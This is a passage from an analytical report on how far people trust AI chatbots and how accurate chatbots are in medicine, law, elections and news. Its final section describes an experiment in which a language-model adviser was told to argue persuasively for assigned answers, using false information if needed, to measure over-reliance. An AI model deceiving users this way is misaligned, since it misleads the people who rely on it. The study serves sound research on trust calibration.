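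0.68 × 72% + 0.32 × 44% ≈ 63%.

(The odds ratio allows for age, gender, education and politics, so the split is approximate.) With the share of weekly users that Ipsos found for the BBC, the result would be

0.35 × 72% + 0.65 × 44% ≈ 54%.

The surplus of frequent users therefore accounts for about nine of the 57 points. The true effect could be larger, because even panel members who rarely use chatbots may be more comfortable with technology than people who never join a panel. But a survey of only these less frequent users would still give 44%, far above 6%.

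Combining this correction with the stricter count closes most of the gap. If the share who trust chatbots "very much" fell in proportion, from 15.6% to about 13%, it would be only seven points above the figure in the Digital News Report, a difference that the change of topic from elections to news could easily explain. This calculation probably understates the effect of the topic, because some of the people who chose "somewhat" would surely have told the Reuters Institute that they trust chatbots' answers. The more of them there are, the more of the gap must come from the topic.

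### How the share of users moves a headline

The international figures on news allow a cleaner calculation. About 10% of people across the 48 markets use chatbots for news each week. With trust at 44% among users and 17% among non-users, the overall figure should be

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 19.7%,

which matches the published 20%. (The sum works only if "users" means people who use chatbots for news. A much larger group uses them for anything at all.) More generally, if u is the share of users, then

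trust = 17% + 27% × u,

so every ten extra users per hundred people add 2.7 points.

| Share who use chatbots for news | Overall trust in news from chatbots |
| --- | --- |
| 4% | 18% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 41% |

Two pollsters could ask the same question, count the answers the same way and still report 20% and 41%, only because one recruited mostly users. Publishing separate figures for users and non-users, as the Reuters Institute does, could prevent this confusion.

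The table holds trust among users and among non-users at present levels as chatbots spread, so it is not a forecast. Early users of a new tool are often the people who think well of it. If later users are more doubtful, trust among users will fall as chatbots spread.

In the same figures, about 22% of people who trust news from chatbots use them for it (4.4 ÷ 19.7), compared with about 7% of people who don't trust it. The Reuters Institute thinks that trust influences use here because asking a chatbot for news is still a deliberate act, whereas people often come across news on social media by accident. But trust alone isn't enough to make people use chatbots for news, since nearly four fifths of those who trust it don't.

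### Differences between countries

Scepticism is strongest in Europe and the English-speaking world. In nine of the 31 countries in the 2026 index, a majority called chatbots untrustworthy, and Ipsos notes that all nine are European or English-speaking. The Digital News Report shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a chart in which Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa rank comparatively high on both trust in chatbots for news and use of them, while Britain, Germany and the United States rank lower. Differences in trust statistically account for 81% of the variation in use between countries.

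In the largest comparison, the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that three in five people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced ones. The mix of countries can therefore move an international average by up to 20 points, more than half the gap between the Ipsos index (23%) and the top figure from the Global Dialogues (58%).

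Nicole Gillespie, who led the study with Steve Lockey, thinks people in emerging economies trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. They do report more benefits (82% against 65%), and more of them have had training in AI (50% against 32%). Some of the difference may come from the samples, since people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries and respondents in three countries were more urban than the population.

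Wealth doesn't explain everything, though. South Korea is rich, but 14% of its people get news from chatbots every week, compared with 4% in Britain. The Reuters Institute links high use to existing habits, such as getting news through search engines, social media and aggregators instead of directly from newspapers or broadcasters.

Low use doesn't explain British distrust either. With 4% of people using chatbots for news, the formula above gives 18%, three times the actual figure. Even if not one of those users trusted chatbots' answers, trust among the other 96% could be no higher than

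6% ÷ 0.96 ≈ 6%,

compared with 17% among non-users worldwide. Britons who have never asked a chatbot for news are much more suspicious of it than people elsewhere who have never done so. They must have got that impression from something other than their own experience with it.

### Government and domestic AI in China

One possible source is people's opinion of the institutions around the technology. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, tested this with 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. The participants, many of them students, rated two kinds of trust in the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 5. Cognitive trust concerned competence and reliability, while affective trust concerned more emotional matters, such as willingness to share feelings with the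 chatbot. Participants also rated the government's competence and honesty in dealing with AI.

DeepSeek scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50) and clearly higher on affective trust (3.44 against 3.18), but its advantage depended on how much participants trusted the government. The results below are for participants whose trust in government was one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) below or above the average.

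| Trust in government | DeepSeek, cognitive | ChatGPT, cognitive | DeepSeek, affective | ChatGPT, affective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People who thought little of the government rated the two chatbots about equally competent. Those who thought well of it rated DeepSeek higher on both measures, especially the emotional one. Huang and colleagues infer that confidence in the state carries over to products it regulates, and that loyal users see a domestic chatbot's content filters as protection. The ratings are consistent with the first inference, but the second is speculation because the trust questions didn't ask about filters.

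ChatGPT also scored higher among people who trusted the government, although Beijing restricts access to it and many Chinese users need special software to use it. Perhaps some people are more inclined to trust than others, as Mayer and colleagues proposed, or perhaps some give higher ratings whatever the question. The participants were young, educated and interested enough in AI to use chatbots from two countries, so they do not represent China as a whole. Their answers do suggest that "AI chatbots" is too broad a category for some respondents, who would answer differently depending on which chatbot the pollster meant.

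### Saying and doing

In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, stated trust was also only loosely tied to behaviour. While 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 66% used it with some regularity. Among employees, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. The employee results come from more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

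Part of this contrast comes from the questions. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent questions about one of four subjects: generative AI (which writes text or makes images), AI for diagnosing and treating patients, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The 46% therefore does not measure trust in chatbots specifically. Someone may distrust a program that screens job applicants and still paste a paragraph from ChatGPT into an email without checking it.

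But the contrast remains when the comparison is limited to workers. BGNES's *50% of workers do not fully trust the artificial intelligence they use*, a news agency's report on the same study, states that almost half of the workers who use AI don't trust it. If "almost half" means at least 45%, no more than 55% trust it. If the 66% refers to the same workers, at least 11% must rely on unchecked output from a technology they say they don't trust, even if every worker who trusts AI skips the checks. The real share is probably higher, because some workers who trust AI surely check its work anyway.

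Half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and fewer than half had received any training in it. A worker with a deadline may decide that submitting an unchecked AI draft is better than being late. That worker would be relying on AI without trusting it, though the figures don't show how often people skipped the checks or what was at stake when they did.

Some people trust chatbots but still check their answers. According to Tobitt, 42% of those who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder gives a figure of 4%, under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources", but that is a share of everyone surveyed, and more than nine in ten of them don't use chatbots for news. Verifying what they have read is a more common reason for clicking through among chatbot users than among users of search engines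 or social media. These findings are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that some people may give the answer that makes them look good. Even so, many people who tell pollsters they trust a chatbot evidently don't mean that they accept its answers without checking.

Changes over time also complicate the link between use and trust. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. By the 2025 study, use had risen in those countries and trust had fallen. If use reliably increased trust, trust should have risen too. Newcomers may have been more sceptical than early users, or people may have learned about AI's mistakes by using it. People may also have understood the question differently, since few in 2022 would have thought of a program that writes essays when they heard "AI".

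### Does trust in AI grow out of distrust in people?

Psychologists were studying how people choose between human and machine advice well before ChatGPT, and they found preferences in both directions. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it did better than a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". The two results are compatible because the aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Both studies used simpler programs than today's chatbots, mostly ones that produced a number.

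A more recent idea is that people turn to AI because other people have disappointed them. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented, whether one is physically attractive, or how to take revenge on someone. For each, the students chose to consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. In a group of nine mostly factual situations, they chose AI 74% of the time, but they chose people more often for social and moral matters.

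Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then trained machine-learning models to predict which students would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular. The models used each student's background and how much the student had earlier reported trusting priests, peers, adults and machines. The researchers used a second technique to estimate how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI in all three situations.

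However, the models predicted poorly. Their areas under the curve were 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5, and results varied so much between test runs that 0.5 lies within the stated margin of each. The paper describes the performance as strong because average precision was between 0.86 and 0.88, but that measure is high almost automatically when most people make the same choice. Accuracy was between 61% and 71%, while always predicting "AI" would have been right about 74% of the time in the average situation of this group. A model that identified the students who most often chose AI did better, with an area of 0.74, but even those students chose AI only 33% of the time.

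The design also almost guarantees some link between distrusting people and choosing AI. The students could name only one guide for each situation, so a student who ruled out adults, peers and priests had only machines left. That student might trust chatbots no more than other students do and merely consider them the least bad option, so the link can appear without trust moving from people to AI. On average, the students rated their trust in adults (3.67) and peers (3.58) above their trust in AI (3.16), with only priests and voice assistants lower.

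Evidence from larger groups is mixed. The Chinese results don't fit the theory, since people who trusted the government also gave both chatbots higher ratings. Britain and the United States don't fit it well either. Trust in news fell by five points in both countries in 2026, to 30% in Britain and 25% in the United States, but the share of people who get news from chatbots stayed at 4% and 6%. But asking a chatbot to evaluate a news source is a relatively popular use in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. Doubts about the media may lead people to use chatbots to check the news but not to replace it.

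Even a strong correlation between distrust in people and trust in AI would not show what causes it. People who feel let down by others may turn to chatbots. Or someone who gets used to a chatbot that is always available and never impatient may start to find friends and doctors disappointing. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas worry about this second possibility, that people will gradually lose trust in each other as they hand more of their judgment to machines. Loneliness, a bad experience with a doctor or a shortage of good advice nearby could also produce both attitudes. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following the same people for several years to see whether their trust in others falls before or after they start relying on chatbots.

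## How reliable are chatbots and the people they are compared with?

In medicine and law, researchers have given the same questions to AI systems and to professionals. For elections and news, they have mostly tested chatbots alone, so their results show how often chatbots fail but not whether a poll worker or reporter would have done better.

### Medicine

A Microsoft AI system diagnosed complex cases more accurately than doctors in a study that *Science* published in October 2026 and the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In the system, MAI-DxO, several AI agents imitate a panel of doctors by questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal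 of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

MAI-DxO's lead over doctors depends on what the researchers let the doctors use. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) presented an earlier version of the study, in which MAI-DxO scored up to 85%. The 21 doctors in that version scored 19.9%, but they were all generalists and had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. MAI-DxO therefore scored about 4.3 times as high as the doctors in 2025 (85 ÷ 19.9), but about 2.3 times as high in 2026 (83 ÷ 36), when the doctors had reference works. MAI-DxO's own score was about the same both times, and the ratio fell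 mostly because the doctors could look things up.

Doctors in practice can also ask for help. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases this difficult, and that Microsoft tested neither. The 36% therefore applies to family doctors and general internists working alone on cases they would usually refer to someone else. The emergency cases are closer to a generalist's normal work, but the doctors in the study had only a simulated case and no patient to examine, so the 47% doesn't mean that emergency doctors misdiagnose half their patients.

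The study also did not measure whether anyone would have got better. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

Chatbots may be less reliable at helping patients in conversation than at answering medical questions directly. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). They asked what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would. When given the same situations directly, the three models named a relevant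 condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Some participants left out details the model needed. In other conversations, the chatbot named a relevant condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. All three models date from the first half of 2024, and today's are much more capable. But more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already got 95% of those right on their own. The drop of about 60 percentage points happened in the conversation. A newer chatbot might reduce it by asking better follow-up questions, but Bean's trial did not test current ones.

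*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts as clinicians in simulated psychiatric encounters. Averaged over five objective measures of competence, the trainees scored 27 percentage points higher than Baichuan-M2, the strongest model built specifically for medicine, and the experts scored 37 points higher. In subjective ratings, the best models beat the experts on expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but the experts rated higher on interviewing and slightly higher on their notes. Someone who judges a therapist mainly by warmth might therefore prefer the chatbot, even though the experts were better at getting the information they needed.

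### Law

The gap between chatbots and professionals is smaller in legal research than in medicine. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a comparison of lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialised legal research products, using about 200 questions on American law. Graders assessed whether each answer was correct, cited proper authorities and was in a form a lawyer could use. The lawyers, who worked without AI, scored 69% overall, and the four products scored between 74% and 78%.

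A lawyer might give questions like these to a junior colleague, with the legal issue already identified. A tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit may not know which facts matter or that there is a deadline, and lawyers spend much of a first meeting finding such things out. The result is therefore good evidence of how reliable chatbots are when lawyers use them, but weaker evidence of how reliable they are for tenants.

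### Elections

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, on common voter questions. The researchers copied their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

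The products differed widely. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each of the seven gave about the same number of answers, their error rates must add up to

7 × 13.9 ≈ 97 points.

Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT account for about 68 of these, which leaves 29 for the other four products, an average of about 7% each. On that average, a voter who asked Claude would have been more than four times as likely to get a wrong or outdated answer as one who asked a typical product among those four.

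Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, the interface explains little of the error rate. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

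Other tests of election questions gave quite different figures, partly because the testers counted different things as failures. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, rated answers to general questions about voting. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on many news topics, including elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), in The Washington Post, had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. An older test, covered by Fortune (2024), used five models from the time of the previous presidential campaign.

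| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop covered by Fortune, 2024 | Inaccurate | More than half |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% (Grok nearly 52%) |
| ISD, September 2026 | Incomplete, unclear, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| ISD, September 2026 | Could meaningfully mislead a voter | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated on how to vote | 13.9% |
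| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Could mislead a voter on how to vote | 5.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Guide left out the congressional district | 48% |

Chatbots have probably improved since 2024, but the table can't show by how much, because no two of these groups used the same questions. Some tasks were also much harder than others. A voter guide, for example, has to get every race and candidate right for one address. ChatGPT added a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Schaul and Duncan traced many errors to websites whose content seemed AI-generated.

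Forum AI's most alarming figure is that 90% of chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% of all answers failed only on bias or sources. Those faults matter, but reading the 90% as an error rate would make chatbots seem far less accurate than they are.

None of these groups tested people on the same questions. The closest human comparison is an experiment by Ariel White and colleagues (2015), *What Do I Need to Vote?* They emailed questions about voting to more than 7,000 local election officials in the United States. Officials were less likely to reply to senders with Latino names than to senders with non-Latino white names, and their replies to Latino names were worse. AI products have a similar weakness. In Gardner's figures, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer,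 compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker who gets nothing useful from a chatbot might not do better by emailing an election official.

### News

The largest test of chatbots on news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists checked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context and editorialising (adding a point of view that the cited source does not contain). They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least one issue of any kind in 81%.

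The 45% covers significant problems with sourcing and context as well as accuracy, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. These included answers that cited no source or cited a page that didn't support the claim, even if the claim was true. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20% of answers, and a serious lack of context affected 14%.

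One product also raises the average a good deal. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be

(37 + 36 + 30) ÷ 3 ≈ 34%.

In one answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence, altered a quotation from it and linked to a British newspaper's video instead of the segment.

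The raters were journalists at organisations that lose readers to AI products and want more control over how those products use their work. They also knew they were reading a machine's answers. Their ratings may still be right, and many of the faults, such as a link to the wrong video, are easy for anyone to confirm. But a journalist might be stricter about context in a chatbot's answer than in a colleague's article, and the study included no human-written answers to test for this.

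Newspapers also make many errors. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources, and they found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. This doesn't show that newspapers are less reliable than chatbots, because a source may object to a misspelt name or to a story's emphasis, while the EBU's 45% leaves out minor issues. The EBU's 81%, which covers answers with an issue of any size, is a closer match, but it includes problems of sourcing and context that Maier's respondents had less reason to look for. Chatbots that search the web also depend on news stories, so they can repeat journalists' errors and add their own.

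The EBU report also quotes a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. This is one of the few cases where a trust question and an accuracy test concern roughly the same task. The products tested made a significant accuracy error in one news answer in five, so complete trust is too much, unless respondents had easier tasks in mind, such as summaries of their own emails.

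### A model alone, with a user, and on real questions

The medical results show how far a model's score on its own can be from the score of people who use it. A rough model explains why better answers may not close the gap. For a user to end up with the right answer from a chatbot, the user has to describe the problem well enough, the chatbot has to get it right, and the user has to accept the right answer:

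user's success = chance of a good description × chance of a right answer × chance of accepting it

Suppose the chances are 70%, 95% and 60%. The user then succeeds about 40% of the time (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60). A perfect chatbot would raise that only to 42%, while one that drew out a good description every time would raise it to 57%. The formula leaves out users who would have found the answer anyway. Psychologists have directly tested a separate question, whether people recognise the right answer when they see it.

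Users can also correct a chatbot's errors. A lawyer who looks up every case it cites will catch the invented ones, so the two together may be more reliable than either alone. A score for the model alone therefore doesn't show whether users make the results better or worse.

The choice of questions matters as well, even if the user and the chatbot stay the same. In the EBU study, leaving out problems with sourcing, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Someone who asked nine questions like the first for every one like the second would run into significant issues in

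0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 48% ≈ 13%

of answers. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 44%. Both people could honestly report their experience of the same four chatbots and disagree completely about whether to trust them.

Testers have tried to use realistic questions. Innovating for the Public Good used autocomplete suggestions, which show what people type into a search engine, but people often tell a chatbot much more about themselves. The EBU used questions from real audiences but told the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

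Some questions that people ask chatbots have no correct answer to test against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed a ballot, sent it to Claude and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined at first, but supplied voter guides after Taylor asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting. A researcher could check whether the links worked and whether the candidates were on the ballot, but could not grade Taylor's votes as right or wrong.

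### Different products and changing versions

Chatbots vary in reliability. Suppose a voter is 86% confident in any chatbot's answer about how to vote, which matches the average in the October test. That confidence is about 19 points too high for Claude and 7 points too low for a typical product among the four with the fewest errors. The voter's trust is perfectly calibrated for chatbots as a class, but ChatGPT is the only product it fits especially well, with a gap of four points.

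A product's record in one field is also a poor guide to its record in another. Copilot and ChatGPT did about equally well in the EBU's news study, but Copilot's answers about voting were wrong or outdated about two and a half times as often as ChatGPT's. The two tests were more than a year apart, so the difference might come from the subject or from changes to the products.

Chatbots change quickly, and not always for the better. Between the BBC's earlier round of the news test and the later one, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions. But when NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources, gave ten leading chatbots news prompts in August 2025, they responded with false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*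 (2026). A year after the August 2025 test, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 30 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), though some of the AI summaries on search pages warranted more caution.

Refusals make these trends harder to interpret. A chatbot that declines to answer makes no factual errors, so its error rate can rise when its developers make it answer more questions. In the EBU study, the assistants refused 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the first BBC round. Testers can draw opposite conclusions from the same change, depending on whether they count refusals as failures or leave them out.

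A product can change during a test. While researchers were collecting answers for States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search stopped giving written summaries for many queries, especially those about elections, and showed lists of links instead. Anyone who had learned how far to trust the summaries then had to learn how far to trust whatever they used instead.

### Officials and clergy

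Researchers can check an answer about a registration deadline against the official calendar. They can't check most of what people want from a member of parliament or a priest this way, so before comparing officials and clergy with chatbots, they have to decide what officials and clergy should be reliable at.

One possible measure of politicians' reliability is whether they keep their promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson et al., 2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their pledges, and parties that governed alone kept the most. This suggests that politicians' reputation for breaking promises is partly undeserved. But the study covers parties rather than individual representatives, and a party may break a pledge because its coalition partner refuses to support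 it. Dropping a promise after an economic crash may also serve voters better than keeping it.

Acting in people's interests is closer to what the Global Dialogues asked about, but harder to score. In 1774 the politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that representatives owe voters their judgment, and betray them by sacrificing it to voters' opinions. People who think representatives should carry out voters' wishes will mark one down for defying the polls, but people who agree with Burke won't. Constituents' interests also conflict. A vote for rent control may help a tenant and cost the landlord money, so the same representative can be reliable for one and unreliable for the other.

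Faithfulness to a tradition is an obvious standard for clergy. A theologian could test whether a priest correctly describes what the Catholic Church teaches about divorce, and could give a chatbot the same test. But members of a tradition often disagree about who may interpret it, so they may also disagree about whether a reformer is faithful or a heretic. People of different faiths also have no agreed way to check whether the teaching itself is true. Many people also want things from clergy that have little to do with information, such as keeping a confession secret or sitting with a dying parent.

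We can check some of the trust people place in clergy against records of their conduct. Researchers at John Jay College reported in 2004 that about 4% of Catholic priests who had served in the United States between 1950 and 2002 had faced allegations of sexually abusing minors. That figure is relevant to a parent deciding whether to leave a child with a priest, but hardly relevant to a student who wants the priest to explain a parable. In Baier's terms, the parent and the student trust the priest with different things.

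When a survey puts trust in chatbots at 58% and trust in elected officials at 28%, chatbots' accuracy on deadlines and diagnoses can't show whether that ranking is mistaken, because respondents may have different tasks in mind. One may want someone to explain a new tax, and a chatbot may well be the better choice for that. Another may want someone to stop the local hospital from closing, which only the representative has the power to fight. Accuracy tests also don't show whether chatbots act in people's interests, since a chatbot could get every fact right and still flatter its users.

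Doctors and chatbots are easier to compare, but ranking doctors higher is not proof of miscalibrated trust either. MAI-DxO's results might suggest that chatbots deserve more trust, but most respondents were probably comparing a doctor who can examine them, prescribe and refer with a chatbot they would have to use on their own. Bean's participants got little benefit from using chatbots that way, so trusting doctors more could be a sensible judgment about what a patient gets from each.

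Even if we knew exactly how accurate each source was, it would be hard to tell from polls whether people's trust matched that accuracy, because polls report how many people trust a source, not how confident each person is in it. Suppose everyone knows that a chatbot gets 86% of voting questions right. People who don't mind the occasional mistake may accept its answers unchecked, while more cautious people want 95% accuracy. A poll could then find that 58% trust the chatbot, even though everyone knows how accurate it is. The poll would give the same result if 58% of people wrongly thought the chatbot was always right and the other 42% wrongly thought it was always wrong.

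## Does trust follow accuracy?

Polls can't show whether people have more confidence in a chatbot's right answers than in its wrong ones, but experiments can.

### Confidence in single answers

Steyvers and colleagues gave 301 English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an early Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions in a few words. Most participants knew too little to judge the exam answers themselves, so they had to rely on the explanations.

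The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probability the model gave each of the letters A to D as the next token, and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 100%. The model's confidence was the rescaled probability of the letter it chose. For a trivia question, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true".

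The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people's confidence barely did. The table gives the area under the curve for each, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Questions | Answers that were right | Area, model's confidence | Area, people's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
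| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

To see what this difference is worth, suppose that a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right and a user has time to check 20 of its answers. Checking 20 at random would catch four of the 20 mistakes on average. If the user checked the 20 answers that seemed least likely to be right, they would catch five or six with the participants' level of discrimination and about nine with the models'. (This assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones follow bell curves of equal width.)

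People were also too confident in the models' answers overall. Their confidence in GPT-3.5's answers differed from its true accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of about 0.29), and on the exam questions their confidence was mostly too high. The models' own confidence was much closer to their accuracy.

Some of this overconfidence probably comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked similar numbers of questions at most levels of model confidence to cover the whole range, so the models did badly on many of them. A participant who knew exactly how well GPT-3.5 usually did on exams could still have been too confident on this set. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much people overrate chatbots in everyday use. It is better evidence of how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because the area under the curve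 doesn't depend on how many of each there are.

Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not reliably better at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5, the area under the curve was 0.60 for people who expected to answer more than half of such questions correctly and 0.58 for the others.

### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

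Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. The area under the curve, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest, a difference small enough to be chance. People were also less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", an effect developers could use.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, two reasons why a model's explanations might sound surer than its probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. A model also writes its explanation after it has given an answer, so the most probable next words support that answer, even if another answer had been almost as probable.

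All three models are old, and current ones are right far more often. Better models could eliminate overconfidence even if users' confidence stayed the same. Someone who is 80% confident in every answer overtrusts a model that is right 55% of the time and undertrusts one that is right 95% of the time. But higher accuracy wouldn't by itself help people spot the remaining mistakes, which may be harder to notice.

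### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used newer models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and measured reliance instead of confidence. They wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing ones that people often get wrong. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and people have to say whether it reaches half its ten-day size on day five or day nine (the correct answer). In a trial run, students got 47% right, slightly worse than chance, though their average confidence was 64%.

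Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told them that the advisor might not always be correct, but not that it was a language model or that it had instructions to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, with false information if necessary.

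In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. The four experiments differed in who took part, whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and which question came last.

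| Experiment | Participants | Told correct answers? | Last question | Followed adviser that had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, GPT-4.5 | 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | 128 students | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | 106 students | Yes | One they were sure about and had right | 67% | | 21% |
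| 3, GPT-4.5 | 97 students | No | One they were sure about and had right | 38% | | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 103 students | Yes | One they were sure about and had right | 25% | | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 students | No | One they were sure about and had right | 19% | | 16% |
| 4, GPT-5 | 140 adults | Yes | One they were sure about | 90% | 55% | |
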